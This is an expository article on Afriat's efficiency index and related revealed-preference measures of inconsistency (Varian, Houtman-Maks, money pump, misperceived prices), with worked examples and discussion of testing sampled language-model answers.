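# Afriat's efficiency index as a measure of incoherent preferences in AI systems, and what it means when outputs are sampled

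## Choices from budgets, revealed preference and sampled answers

Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) or the Afriat index, measures how nearly a set of choices could have come from maximising a single utility function. A utility function gives every option a score, and whoever maximises it takes the highest-scoring option available. The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean smaller contradictions among the choices. An older test shows only whether the choices are consistent, while the index also measures how far they fall short. The economist Sydney Afriat proposed it in 1973 for consumers who divide an income between goods, and it became the standard measure in laboratory studies of human decision-making. Since 2023, researchers have also computed it on the answers of language models, which are sampled at random.

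### Budgets and revealed preference

A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, such as two litres of milk and five cookies. A budget consists of prices and an income, which together determine the bundles a buyer can afford. With two goods, the affordable bundles fill a triangle, and those that use up the whole income lie on its sloping edge, the budget line. An observation consists of one budget and the bundle the buyer chose from it, and a dataset is a finite list of observations. Income is normally defined as the cost of the chosen bundle, so the buyer spends all of it by definition.

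Nobody can see a utility function, but purchases are evidence about one. Someone who buys bundle x when bundle y costs the same or less shows that she ranks x at least as high as y, and economists say that x is directly revealed preferred to y. If y is strictly cheaper, she could have bought y and spent the change on a little more of everything, so x must rank strictly above y if she likes having more. When x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y is directly revealed preferred to z on another occasion, x is indirectly revealed preferred to z, even if she couldn't afford z when she bought x.

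Without the assumption that the buyer likes having more, or a similar one, no purchase could count as evidence against utility maximisation. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function fits every possible dataset, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles may choose any of them.

Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if one bundle is revealed preferred to another, directly or through a chain, the buyer can't have chosen the second when the first cost strictly less. Let pₜ be the prices and xₜ the chosen bundle in observation t, so that pₜ·xₛ is the cost of bundle xₛ at those prices. GARP then requires that pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ. Paul Samuelson proposed a version for pairs of choices in 1938, and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains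 in 1950 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The name GARP comes from Hal Varian's work of 1982. Afriat called the equivalent condition cyclical consistency, according to Polisson and Quah's *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024).

Two observations are enough to break it. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example with two goods and an income of 1 in both observations:

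| Observation | Prices | Chosen bundle | Cost of the chosen bundle | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 1/2) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |

At the first prices, the buyer chooses (0.4, 0.8), which costs ½ × 0.4 + 1 × 0.8 = 1, her whole income. She could have bought (1, 0) for ½ and kept half her income, so (0.4, 0.8) must have the higher utility. At the second prices, she buys (1, 0) for 1, although (0.4, 0.8) would have cost 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and left her a fifth of her income, so (1, 0) must have the higher utility. No utility function can satisfy both requirements. Her spending is also odd, because she spends most of her income on whichever good is more expensive, 80% on the second good at the first prices and all of it on the first good at the second prices.

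### Afriat's theorem

A utility maximiser always passes GARP. Utility can never rise along a chain of revealed preferences, and it would fall at a final link where the rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the chosen one, so a chain that returned to its starting point would give the first bundle a higher utility than itself. Afriat (1964) proved the more surprising converse in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which appeared in a journal in 1967, the year economists usually give for the theorem. A utility function rationalises a dataset if, in every observation, the chosen bundle scores at least as high as every other affordable bundle. Afriat's theorem states that a finite dataset satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalises it. A concave function has diminishing returns, meaning that a blend of two bundles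 never scores below the same blend of their scores.

So GARP is the only restriction that utility maximisation places on a finite list of purchases from ordinary budgets. If any utility function that rules out satiation fits the data, then a continuous and concave one fits too, so no finite set of purchases could show that a buyer's utility lacks those properties.

Between the axiom and the utility function stands a third equivalent condition, the Afriat inequalities. They ask for a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each observation such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

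uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle chosen in observation t. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that Varian showed λₜ can be read as the marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility that one more unit of income would have brought in observation t. The last factor is how much more bundle xₛ costs than bundle xₜ at the prices of observation t. Each inequality therefore limits how much better xₛ can be than xₜ to this extra cost, converted into utility at the rate λₜ. The limit holds because returns diminish, so the marginal rate overstates the gain from a larger change. Given the data, the inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, so a computer can quickly check whether a solution exists.

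For the two observations above, Afriat's inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 0.5λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 0.2λ₂. They have no solution with positive λ₁ and λ₂, because the first implies u₂ < u₁ and the second implies u₁ < u₂.

Now change the second choice from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1), which also costs exactly 1 at the second prices. At the first prices it would cost 1.25, more than the buyer had, so her first purchase no longer reveals anything about it. One comparison remains and the contradiction is gone. Setting both λs to 1, the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 0.25 and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 0.2, and u₁ = 0 with u₂ = 0.2 satisfies them. Dziewulski and colleagues show how to turn such numbers into a utility function: for each observation take the right-hand side of the inequality, with an arbitrary bundle in place of xₛ, and let the utility be the smallest of the results. For a bundle of a units of the first good and b of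 the second, that gives

U(a, b) = the smaller of a/2 + b − 1 and a + b/2 − 0.8.

Every bundle in the first budget has a/2 + b at most 1, so none scores above 0, the score of (0.4, 0.8). No bundle in the second budget scores above 0.2, the score of (0.5, 1). The function therefore rationalises both choices. Many other functions do too, since any u₂ between 0.2 and 0.25 would have worked, as would many other values of λ.

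### Putting a language model through the test

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first study of this kind on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. In an opening message, they told the model to act as a human decision maker and pick the solutions it liked most. In a second, they explained that it would divide 100 points between two goods. The model then did this in 25 rounds with different prices. In the version about risk, the goods were two assets, A and B, each with a 50% chance of being the only one to pay out. In each round, the researchers told the model that a point in A would return M dollars and a point in B would return N dollars, and asked for an allocation. They drew M and N at random between 0.1 and 1, with at least one no lower than 0.5.

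This task becomes a budget problem if we treat dollars from asset A and dollars from asset B as the two goods. If a point in A returns 0.8 dollars, a dollar from A costs 1.25 points; if a point in B returns 0.2 dollars, a dollar from B costs 5. A reply of 90 points for A and 10 for B is then the bundle (72, 2), bought at prices (1.25, 5) with an income of 100. Twenty-five such replies make a dataset, and the calculation is then the same as for a shopper. Chen and colleagues built three more versions in the same way, in which the two goods were money today and money in a month, a payment to oneself and a payment to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

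The test is less demanding with only two goods, because comparing choices in pairs then makes checking longer chains unnecessary. A two-good experiment therefore doesn't test whether preferences are consistent across many goods. Dziewulski and colleagues report that a perfect utility maximiser can violate GARP when goods come only in whole units, since the bundle she would prefer may not be available. The rounding is probably harmless with 100 points to divide, but it is more of a worry in another format that Chen and colleagues tried, in which the model picks one of 11 preset points on the budget line.

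The classical theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets. Tests on language models treat the prompt as an analogue of the budget and the generated text as the bundle, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, which warns that results vary with the prompt, the model and its version. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests assigning the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency within that role. That seems right, since we wouldn't expect prompts about groceries and about a retirement portfolio to elicit the same utility function. But if two descriptions of the same budget lead to contradictory allocations, he counts the contradiction against the model.

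Passing the test shows that a model's choices are consistent with one another, but not that they serve a good end. In the version with a payment to a stranger, a model passes if it keeps every point at every price, and also if it gives every point away. Andrews likewise notes that the objective behind perfectly coherent behaviour could be terrible, and he offers such tests as a complement to other ways of evaluating and training a model. If a model passes, Afriat's theorem guarantees that its 25 answers are consistent with maximising some utility function, but an additional answer could still reveal a conflict.

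### Answers as draws from a distribution

All of this takes for granted that a budget has one answer. A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one token at random. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give the standard rule for the probabilities, known as softmax:

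P(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i given the text so far, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a positive number. Only differences between logits matter, because the odds of token i against token j are exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/τ). Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of being sampled and their logits differ by 1. The token with the higher logit is sampled about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Its probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls towards zero. At very high temperatures, all tokens in the vocabulary become almost equally likely and the text stops making sense.

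A language model has a probability distribution over answers to a budget question. This distribution is called a stochastic policy when it is defined for every prompt, and one sampled answer is a draw from it. An allocation usually takes several tokens, and the model often writes out some reasoning first. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of a bundle is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that end in it. Buchanan and Foster simplify the problem by using a single token, the letter of the chosen option. They read the logits directly for open-weight models and estimate the same quantities from repeated samples for proprietary ones.

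Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in their main experiment to make the answers deterministic, then repeated it at 0.5 and 1. A temperature of 0 hides how close a decision was, because a model that would otherwise pick an option 51% of the time gives the same answer as one that would pick it 99% of the time. Testers also can't always set the temperature any more. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. With such a model, a dataset with one answer per budget consists of single random draws, with whatever randomness the provider has built in.

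Human choices may also have a random component. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019), 33 people each chose from 108 budgets inside a brain scanner. All of them violated GARP, with between 1 and 2,873 violations per person and a median of 59. Activity in brain regions that track value was higher on the trials that added most to a person's inconsistency, and the researchers propose that the valuation itself fluctuates from moment to moment, though the evidence is correlational. A yes-or-no test gives the same result for one violation as for 2,873, which raises the question of whether a single number can measure how inconsistent a set of choices is.

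Sampling creates a further difficulty, because a number computed from sampled choices may not mean anything. Suppose the two choices in Echenique's example were sampled from a language model. If we asked about the second budget again, we might get (0.5, 1) instead of (1, 0). The contradiction would then disappear, although the model had not changed.

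## How the Afriat index is computed

Afriat turned GARP from a yes-or-no test into a measure by relaxing it until the data pass. Under GARP, a choice counts as evidence about every bundle the buyer could afford, but under the relaxed test it counts only for bundles that would have cost at most a fraction e of what she spent. If she spent 100 and e is 0.9, her choice is still evidence about a bundle that would have cost 85, but not about one that would have cost 95.

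In symbols, bundle xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ at e if

pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ,

and strictly so if the left side is smaller. The dataset satisfies e-GARP if no chain of these comparisons leads from a bundle back to itself with a strict comparison anywhere along the way. At e = 1 this is ordinary GARP. At e = 0 no comparisons remain, because every bundle costs something, so every dataset passes. The Afriat index is the supremum of the values of e at which the dataset satisfies e-GARP, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds.

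Lowering e can only remove comparisons, so a dataset that passes at one value of e also passes at every lower value (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*). Of 1,182 Dutch adults who each chose from 25 budgets, 20% pass at e = 1, 45% at 0.95 and 58% at 0.9 (Polisson, Quah and Renou, *Online Appendix to Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*).

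Afriat's theorem carries over to the relaxed test. Polisson and Quah prove that a dataset satisfies e-GARP exactly when some continuous and increasing utility function ranks each chosen bundle at least as high as every bundle that costs no more than a fraction e of the spending. The Afriat inequalities change only in their last term:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − e xₜ).

The original inequalities have no solution for the two observations in Echenique's example. At e = 0.75 they become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 0.25λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 0.05λ₂, and the values u₁ = 0, u₂ = −0.05, λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 1 satisfy both. At e = 0.8 they again have no solution, because the second becomes u₁ ≤ u₂ while the first still requires u₂ < u₁.

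The same number appears under other names and on other scales. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) call it the rationalizability score. In *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) subtract it from 1, so that a perfect value is 0. Andrews proposes using the same difference as a penalty for training language models.

### Searching for the highest passing value

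The computation starts with a table of cost ratios. Let

rₜₛ = (pₜ·xₛ) / (pₜ·xₜ),

which is what bundle xₛ would have cost in observation t, as a share of what the buyer spent there. In Echenique's example, r₁₂ is 0.5 and r₂₁ is 0.8. Testing the dataset at a given e then takes three steps:

1. Build the comparison matrix. Put a 1 in row t, column s if rₜₛ ≤ e, and a 0 otherwise.
2. Take the transitive closure, which adds the indirect comparisons. The usual method is Warshall's algorithm. It goes through the observations one at a time and, for each observation k, puts a 1 in row t, column s whenever row t has a 1 in column k and row k has a 1 in column s.
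3. Look for a contradiction, which is any pair of observations with a 1 in row t, column s of the completed matrix even though rₛₜ < e.

Bisection finds the index, because a dataset that passes at one value of e also passes at every lower value. The search first tests e = 1. If the dataset fails, the search tests the midpoint between 0 and 1, keeps the half that contains the index, and repeats. Echenique's two observations fail at 1, pass at 0.5 and 0.75, fail at 0.875 and 0.8125, and pass at 0.78125, so after five halvings the index must lie between 0.78125 and 0.8125. Cherchye and colleagues credit the method to Varian and note that m tests bring the estimate within (1/2)ᵐ of the true value. Ten tests are enough for an error below a thousandth.

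Computing the index exactly takes hardly more work. The test result can change only when e crosses one of the ratios in the table, and T observations give at most T² ratios. Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that the index always equals one of these ratios, including the 1s that each bundle gets at its own prices. Their method finds the largest ratio at which the strict comparisons alone form no cycle. It uses only strict comparisons because a dataset can fail e-GARP at the index itself, which is also why the definition needs a supremum rather than a maximum. Echenique's data, for example, fail at exactly 0.8, where the second comparison holds with equality, and pass at every value below it. With 25 observations there are at most 601 candidates, so a binary search through the sorted list needs at most ten tests.

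Warshall's algorithm takes about T³ operations for T observations, or 15,625 for 25 observations, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. Cherchye and colleagues give an exact method for computing the index with a running time proportional to T^2.376 log T. The exponent comes from replacing Warshall's algorithm with faster matrix multiplication, and the logarithm comes from the search over candidate values. This speed depends on using the same e for every observation. They prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if each observation can have its own e.

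### One cycle sets the value

A formula gives the same number without any search over e. Let a cycle be a sequence of different observations that returns to its start, such as 1→2→1 or 1→2→3→1, and give each step t→s the ratio rₜₛ. Find the largest ratio in every cycle. The Afriat index is the smallest of these largest ratios, capped at 1:

Afriat index = min { 1, min over all cycles of (max of rₜₛ over the steps of the cycle) }.

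To see why, take a cycle whose largest ratio is ρ, and suppose that ρ is below 1. At any e between ρ and 1, every step of the cycle is a strict comparison, so the dataset fails and the index can't exceed ρ. At any e below ρ, the step with the largest ratio no longer counts as a comparison, which breaks the cycle. The dataset therefore passes once e is below the largest ratio of every cycle. So the index is the smallest of these largest ratios, unless all of them are above 1, in which case the dataset passes at e = 1.

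Echenique's example has one cycle, 1→2→1, with ratios of 0.5 and 0.8. The larger is 0.8, so the index is 0.8. Now suppose that the same buyer makes a third choice. At prices (4, 1) she picks the bundle (0.9, 0.3), which costs 3.9. The table of ratios becomes:

| Prices from | Bundle 1: (0.4, 0.8) | Bundle 2: (1, 0) | Bundle 3: (0.9, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Observation 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.05 |
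| Observation 3 | 0.62 | 1.03 | 1 |

She couldn't afford bundle 3 when she chose bundle 2, or bundle 2 when she chose bundle 3. Any cycle with a step between those two observations has a largest ratio above 1, so we can ignore it. The two remaining cycles are 1→2→1, where the largest ratio is still 0.8, and 1→3→1, where it is 0.75, so the index falls to 0.75.

Checking every cycle by hand works for three observations, but 25 observations have more than 10²⁴ cycles. A small change to Warshall's algorithm finds the smallest of the cycles' largest ratios without listing the cycles. The algorithm starts from the table of ratios, with infinity in place of the 1s on the diagonal. For each observation k in turn, it replaces the entry in row t, column s with the larger of the entries in row t, column k and row k, column s, if that is smaller, for every t and s. At the end, each diagonal entry is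 the smallest of the largest ratios among the cycles through that observation, and the index is the smallest diagonal entry. In the example, the diagonal entries are 0.75, 0.8 and 0.75, so the index is 0.75, which comes from the cycle through observations 1 and 3.

The index therefore depends only on the largest ratio in a single cycle. It would still be 0.75 if we deleted the second observation, or if the buyer had contradicted herself in a hundred other cycles, each with a largest ratio of 0.76. The smaller ratio in the decisive cycle doesn't affect the index either. Bundle 1 would have cost 62% of what she spent in the third observation, but the index would be the same if it had cost 10%.

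Adding an observation leaves the old cycles in place and may create new ones, so it can lower the index but never raise it. The buyer's index will stay at or below 0.75 however consistent her later choices are. The same holds when the added observations are repeated draws for a budget already in the dataset. A respondent's index for a questionnaire with 50 budgets can't be higher than her index for the first 25, so the full questionnaire is a harder test.

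### When the index is 1 but GARP fails

An index below 1 always means that the data violate GARP, but an index of 1 doesn't guarantee that they satisfy it. Chen, Lanier and Quah give an example. At prices (2, 1) a buyer chooses (4, 4), and at prices (1, 2) she chooses (2, 5), spending 12 each time. At the first prices, (2, 5) would have cost only 9, so (4, 4) must have the higher utility. At the second prices, (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12, so (2, 5) must have at least as high a utility. These requirements conflict, so GARP fails. But the ratios in the cycle are 0.75 and 1, and because the larger is 1, any e below 1 removes the second comparison and with it the contradiction. The index is therefore 1.

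Murphy and Banerjee (2014), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, call such a case a cost efficient violation. In three of the four experimental studies they reviewed, these cases made up most of the violations, so anyone who looked only at the index could have mistaken inconsistent choices for perfectly consistent ones.

It is debatable how much this matters. If the buyer had chosen (3.99, 4.02) instead of (4, 4), she would still have spent 12 at the first prices. The new bundle would have cost 12.03 at the second prices, more than she could afford, and GARP would hold. Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that no measure can both vary continuously with the data and give a perfect score only to datasets that satisfy GARP, because some datasets that fail, like this one, are arbitrarily close to datasets that pass. They also show that whenever the Afriat index is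 1, an arbitrarily small change to the bundles can make the data satisfy GARP. But they warn against treating ties as harmless. Whatever the buyer's utility function, she wastes some money in at least one observation, and small losses add up if she repeats the choices. The index also gives a dataset with many tied cycles the same perfect value as a dataset with one.

An experimenter can choose budgets that avoid ties. In a 2026 lemma, Andrews assumes that the experimenter draws the prices for each observation independently from a continuous distribution, with an income that is fixed or drawn independently of the prices. He also assumes that each choice uses up the whole budget and depends only on the prices and income in its own observation. Under these conditions, with probability one, the index equals 1 exactly when the data satisfy GARP.

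A tie occurs when bundle xₛ costs exactly the income of another observation t at the prices pₜ. With two goods, the price pairs that produce a tie lie on a line whose position depends on xₛ and the income. The buyer chose xₛ without regard to pₜ, so the line does not depend on the experimenter's draw of pₜ, and a draw from a continuous distribution lands on a given line with probability zero. A finite dataset has finitely many pairs of observations, so with probability one it has no ties. If the data contain a contradictory cycle, every step of it is then strict, so the largest ratio in the cycle and the index are both below 1.

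The argument also works for a language model's sampled answers, as long as the sampling for one budget is independent of the prices in the others. If the model sees all the budgets in one conversation, its answer to a later question may depend on earlier prices, and the lemma no longer applies. Starting a new conversation for each budget prevents this dependence.

The other conditions are harder to meet exactly. A prompt can show only a limited number of digits, so its prices never come from a continuous distribution. There are only 91 two-decimal prices from 0.1 to 1, so ties have a positive probability. With whole-number prices and quantities, every cost is a whole number, so costs match the income exactly much more often. Round answers can also fall exactly where two budget lines cross. In the example with whole numbers, the lines cross at (4, 4), which any model that picks equal quantities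 of both goods will choose. Rounding may also leave part of the budget unspent. For example, at prices of 3 and 6, no bundle of whole units costs exactly 100.

Prices with several decimals and fractional quantities make ties rarer, but the surest safeguard is to report the result of the GARP test at e = 1 next to the index. That test requires exact arithmetic, because in floating-point arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, and an error of that size can make an affordable bundle look too expensive. Such errors barely change the index, since it varies continuously with the data.

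## Varian's index and other measures of inconsistency

The Afriat index shrinks every budget by the same fraction, whether or not the choice from that budget contradicts any other. For Echenique's two observations, it shrinks both budgets to 80%, although shrinking only the second would have been enough. *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (Varian, 1990) proposes a separate fraction for each observation. Varian's index shows which choices are hard to reconcile with the rest, but it is much harder to compute. Other economists have instead measured inconsistency by the number of observations discarded, the money lost or the distortion in prices. Which of two systems ranks as more consistent can depend on the measure used.

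### A separate efficiency for each observation

Varian gives each observation t its own efficiency eₜ between 0 and 1, and treats the choice as evidence only about bundles that would have cost at most a fraction eₜ of what the buyer spent. So xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if rₜₛ ≤ eₜ, where rₜₛ is the cost ratio used to compute the Afriat index. He proposes finding the list of efficiencies closest to a list of 1s at which the dataset satisfies this relaxed form of GARP. The loss in observation t is 1 − eₜ, the share of her income that we allow the buyer to have wasted there. Polisson and Quah prove their version of Afriat's theorem for separate efficiencies as well as for a single e.

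Echenique's example has one cycle, with ratios of 0.5 and 0.8. We can break the cycle by lowering e₁ to just below 0.5 or e₂ to just below 0.8. The second option requires a smaller reduction, so the efficiencies are (1, 0.8), the total loss is 0.2 and the mean loss is 0.1.

"Closest" needs a rule for combining the losses. Varian left the rule open and gave the sum of squares as an example. Cherchye and colleagues consider a whole family of rules, which minimise

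(Σₜ (1 − eₜ)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ ≥ 1.

At ρ = 1 this is the total loss. Larger values of ρ give more weight to large losses, and as ρ goes to infinity only the largest loss counts, which gives the Afriat index. A loss of 0.3 in one observation counts as much as three losses of 0.1 when ρ is 1, but three times as much if we add up the squared losses. From here on, Varian's index means the mean loss, and the mean efficiency is 1 minus the mean loss.

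Varian was dissatisfied with statistical tests of utility maximisation. Hardly anyone maximises utility exactly, so with enough data a test will reject the hypothesis even for a buyer who comes very close. He thought economists should ask how much money a buyer loses by departing from maximisation, and he compared these losses to the residuals of a regression, which show how badly the model fits each data point.

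The same idea works when we assume a particular utility function. The efficiency of an observation is the lowest cost of reaching the utility of the chosen bundle, divided by what the buyer spent. Varian applied this to total American consumption from 1947 to 1987, using a utility function that implies fixed spending shares for durables, nondurables and services. The average efficiency loss was about 2%. The data satisfy GARP, so this loss reflects a poor choice of utility function rather than inconsistency.

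### Why the best efficiencies are hard to find

Lowering a single e removes comparisons in a fixed order, so bisection finds the Afriat index. With a separate efficiency for each observation, we have to choose where to break each cycle, and these choices affect one another when an observation belongs to several cycles.

Suppose the buyer in Echenique's example makes her second choice three times, at the same prices. Each copy contradicts the first observation. Lowering the efficiency of all three copies to 0.8 removes the contradictions with a total reduction of 0.6, but lowering e₁, the efficiency of the first observation, to 0.5 removes them with a reduction of only 0.5. With two copies, lowering the copies would have been the smaller reduction, at 0.4. So repeating one choice can change which observation gets the lower efficiency.

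Each efficiency in the best list is either 1 or one of the ratios in that observation's row of the table. With 25 observations, there are up to 25 candidates for each efficiency, or about 10³⁵ combinations. Cherchye and colleagues prove that no shortcut is likely to exist. Their proof turns a known hard problem about networks of points joined by lines into a dataset. For any such network, the dataset has one observation and one good for each point. In each observation, the buyer spends her income of 1 on one unit of that point's good. The goods of the points joined to it cost almost nothing, and all other goods cost 2.

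Two observations in this dataset directly contradict each other when a line joins their points, and removing the contradiction requires giving up almost all of one of the two budgets. The observations that keep their budgets therefore correspond to points with no lines between them. An algorithm that finds the best efficiencies could also be used to find the largest set of unconnected points. This is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The result holds for every fixed ρ, and the only exception is the limiting case, the Afriat index.

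Varian's index can be computed for 25 budgets, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. The Afriat index gives bounds on it. Let L be 1 minus the Afriat index and T the number of observations. Shrinking every budget by L, or slightly more, removes all contradictions, so the mean loss is at most L. In the cycle that determines the Afriat index, every ratio is at most 1 − L, so breaking the cycle requires a loss of at least L in some observation. The mean loss is therefore at least L/T. For Echenique's data the bounds are 0.1 and 0.2, and the true value is at the lower end. With 25 observations the upper bound is 25 times the lower one, and that range is often too wide to be useful.

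In a companion paper, *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990), Varian described a quick approximate procedure. It starts with every efficiency at 1. For each observation, it finds the cheapest bundle that is revealed preferred to the chosen one and divides its cost by the amount spent. In Echenique's example this gives 0.5 and 0.8. Among the observations that cause contradictions, the procedure takes the one with the highest value below 1, lowers its efficiency to that value, and repeats until no contradiction remains. Here it finds the best answer, (1, 0.8). With three copies of the second choice, it would lower each copy to 0.8 and miss the smaller total reduction, which comes from lowering only the first choice's efficiency to 0.5.

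Varian applied the procedure to 38 long-term patients at a state hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on cigarettes, candy, clothes and other goods. Over seven weeks the experimenters doubled and halved some of the prices. Nine patients violated GARP. Of the 266 weekly choices, the procedure lowered the efficiency of only 14, five of them to below 0.95. The patient with the lowest Afriat index, 0.81, needed adjustments in only two of the seven weeks, one to 0.81 and the other to 0.99. The Afriat index can't provide this week-by-week detail.

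Researchers can get an exact answer with a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each pair of observations, an unknown equal to 0 or 1 records whether the comparison survives. Each observation also gets a utility number, which cannot rise along a surviving comparison and must fall if that comparison is strict. This rules out contradictory cycles. In *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming*, Demuynck and Rehbeck give programs of this type for the mean version of Varian's index and for two of the measures below, and try them on experimental datasets.

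### Discarding observations or comparisons

The Houtman-Maks index, proposed in 1985, is the largest fraction of observations that satisfies GARP. It amounts to Varian's problem with every efficiency restricted to 0 or 1, so each choice counts either fully or not at all. For Echenique's data it is 1/2, since either observation is consistent on its own.

Varian objected that the Houtman-Maks index discards an observation even if it violates GARP only slightly. If the ratios in the cycle had both been 0.99, the index would still be 1/2, while the mean loss would fall from 0.1 to 0.005. The index is also hard to compute. Cherchye and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the right one.

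The Houtman-Maks index has the advantage that it counts observations instead of shrinking budgets. The Afriat index shrinks each budget towards the point where the buyer has nothing, which makes sense if more is always better. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) deals with surveys in which respondents may have a favourite point and dislike going beyond it. There is then no single natural point to shrink towards, so the paper uses the Houtman-Maks index. The same problem would arise if we asked a language model for its preferred amount of something, such as the length of a report.

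Dean and Martin's minimum cost index, from 2016, discards comparisons instead of whole observations. Discarding the comparison between xₜ and xₛ costs pₜ·(xₜ − xₛ), the money the buyer would have saved in observation t by taking xₛ. The index is the lowest total cost of removing all contradictions, as a share of total spending. In Echenique's example, we can discard the first comparison at a cost of 0.5 or the second at a cost of 0.2, so the index is 0.2/2 = 0.1, the same as Varian's mean loss.

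The two measures differ when one choice takes part in several contradictions. With three copies of the second choice, the smallest total loss that removes the cycles comes from discarding three comparisons at 0.2 each, so the minimum cost index is 0.6/4 = 0.15. Varian's mean loss is 0.5/4 = 0.125, because a single reduction of 0.5 to the first budget removes three comparisons and counts only once. If spending is the same in every observation, Varian's mean loss cannot exceed the minimum cost index, since we can lower each efficiency just far enough to remove the same comparisons.

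Shiozawa (2015), in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, proves that the minimum cost index is also NP-hard to compute, by linking it to the problem of removing the fewest arrows from a network so that no loop remains. Polynomial-time approximation algorithms for that problem give approximate values of the index.

Engineers also use these measures for machines. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats them as margins of robustness, which indicate how close a system's recorded choices come to utility maximisation. It discusses how radars that adapt to their surroundings could use such measures to hide their objective from an adversary who watches their behaviour. A low score can therefore result from a deliberate strategy, and doesn't prove that a system has no stable objective.

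### Money pumps

Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. It measures how much a trader could earn from a buyer's inconsistency. In Echenique's example, suppose the two sets of prices alternate, so that the trader can buy a bundle at one set and sell it at the other. He buys (1, 0) at the first prices for 0.5 and (0.4, 0.8) at the second prices for 0.8, spending 1.3 in total. The buyer pays 1 for (0.4, 0.8) at the first prices and 1 for (1, 0) at the second, as she did in the data. The trader makes a profit of 0.7, which is 35% of her spending of 2. In symbols, the profit is

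p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Unlike the Afriat index and Varian's index, the money pump depends on every step in a cycle. If (1, 0) had cost only 0.1 at the first prices, the Afriat index would still be 0.8 and the mean loss still 0.1, because breaking the second comparison would still require the smallest adjustment. The money pump would rise from 0.35 to 0.55. The buyer's first choice would then reveal a much stronger preference for (0.4, 0.8), making it stranger that she later gives up that bundle to buy (1, 0).

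Each cycle in a dataset has its own money pump, so the index needs a rule for combining them too. One option is to take the worst cycle, which standard network algorithms can find quickly. Averaging over all cycles is harder because there can be so many. Economists are still working on the problem. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), for example, uses the same shopping records as Echenique, Lee and Shum.

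### Misjudged prices

All of these measures express inconsistency in terms of money or observations. A different approach starts from the condition for an optimal choice between two goods. If a buyer purchases some of each, her marginal rate of substitution (the rate at which she is willing to trade one for the other) must equal the ratio of their prices. Otherwise she could gain by shifting some spending from one good to the other.

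de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, measure how far a buyer is from satisfying this condition. Their index is the smallest ε for which some well-behaved utility function satisfies

1 − ε ≤ (marginal rate of substitution) / (price ratio) ≤ 1/(1 − ε)

for every pair of goods in every observation. They prove that ε also has another meaning: it is the smallest misperception of relative prices that would make all the choices optimal.

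In Echenique's example, good 1 costs twice as much as good 2 in the second observation. If the buyer had believed that it cost only 4/3 as much, the two bundles would have seemed equally expensive. At any lower perceived ratio, her choice of (1, 0) would no longer reveal that she prefers it to (0.4, 0.8). The perceived ratio of 4/3 is two thirds of the true one, so ε is 1/3. Removing the conflict through the first observation instead would take an ε of 0.625, so the index is the smaller value, 1/3. A trader who exchanged goods with her at the prices she perceives, and with the market at the true prices, could turn every dollar into $1.50.

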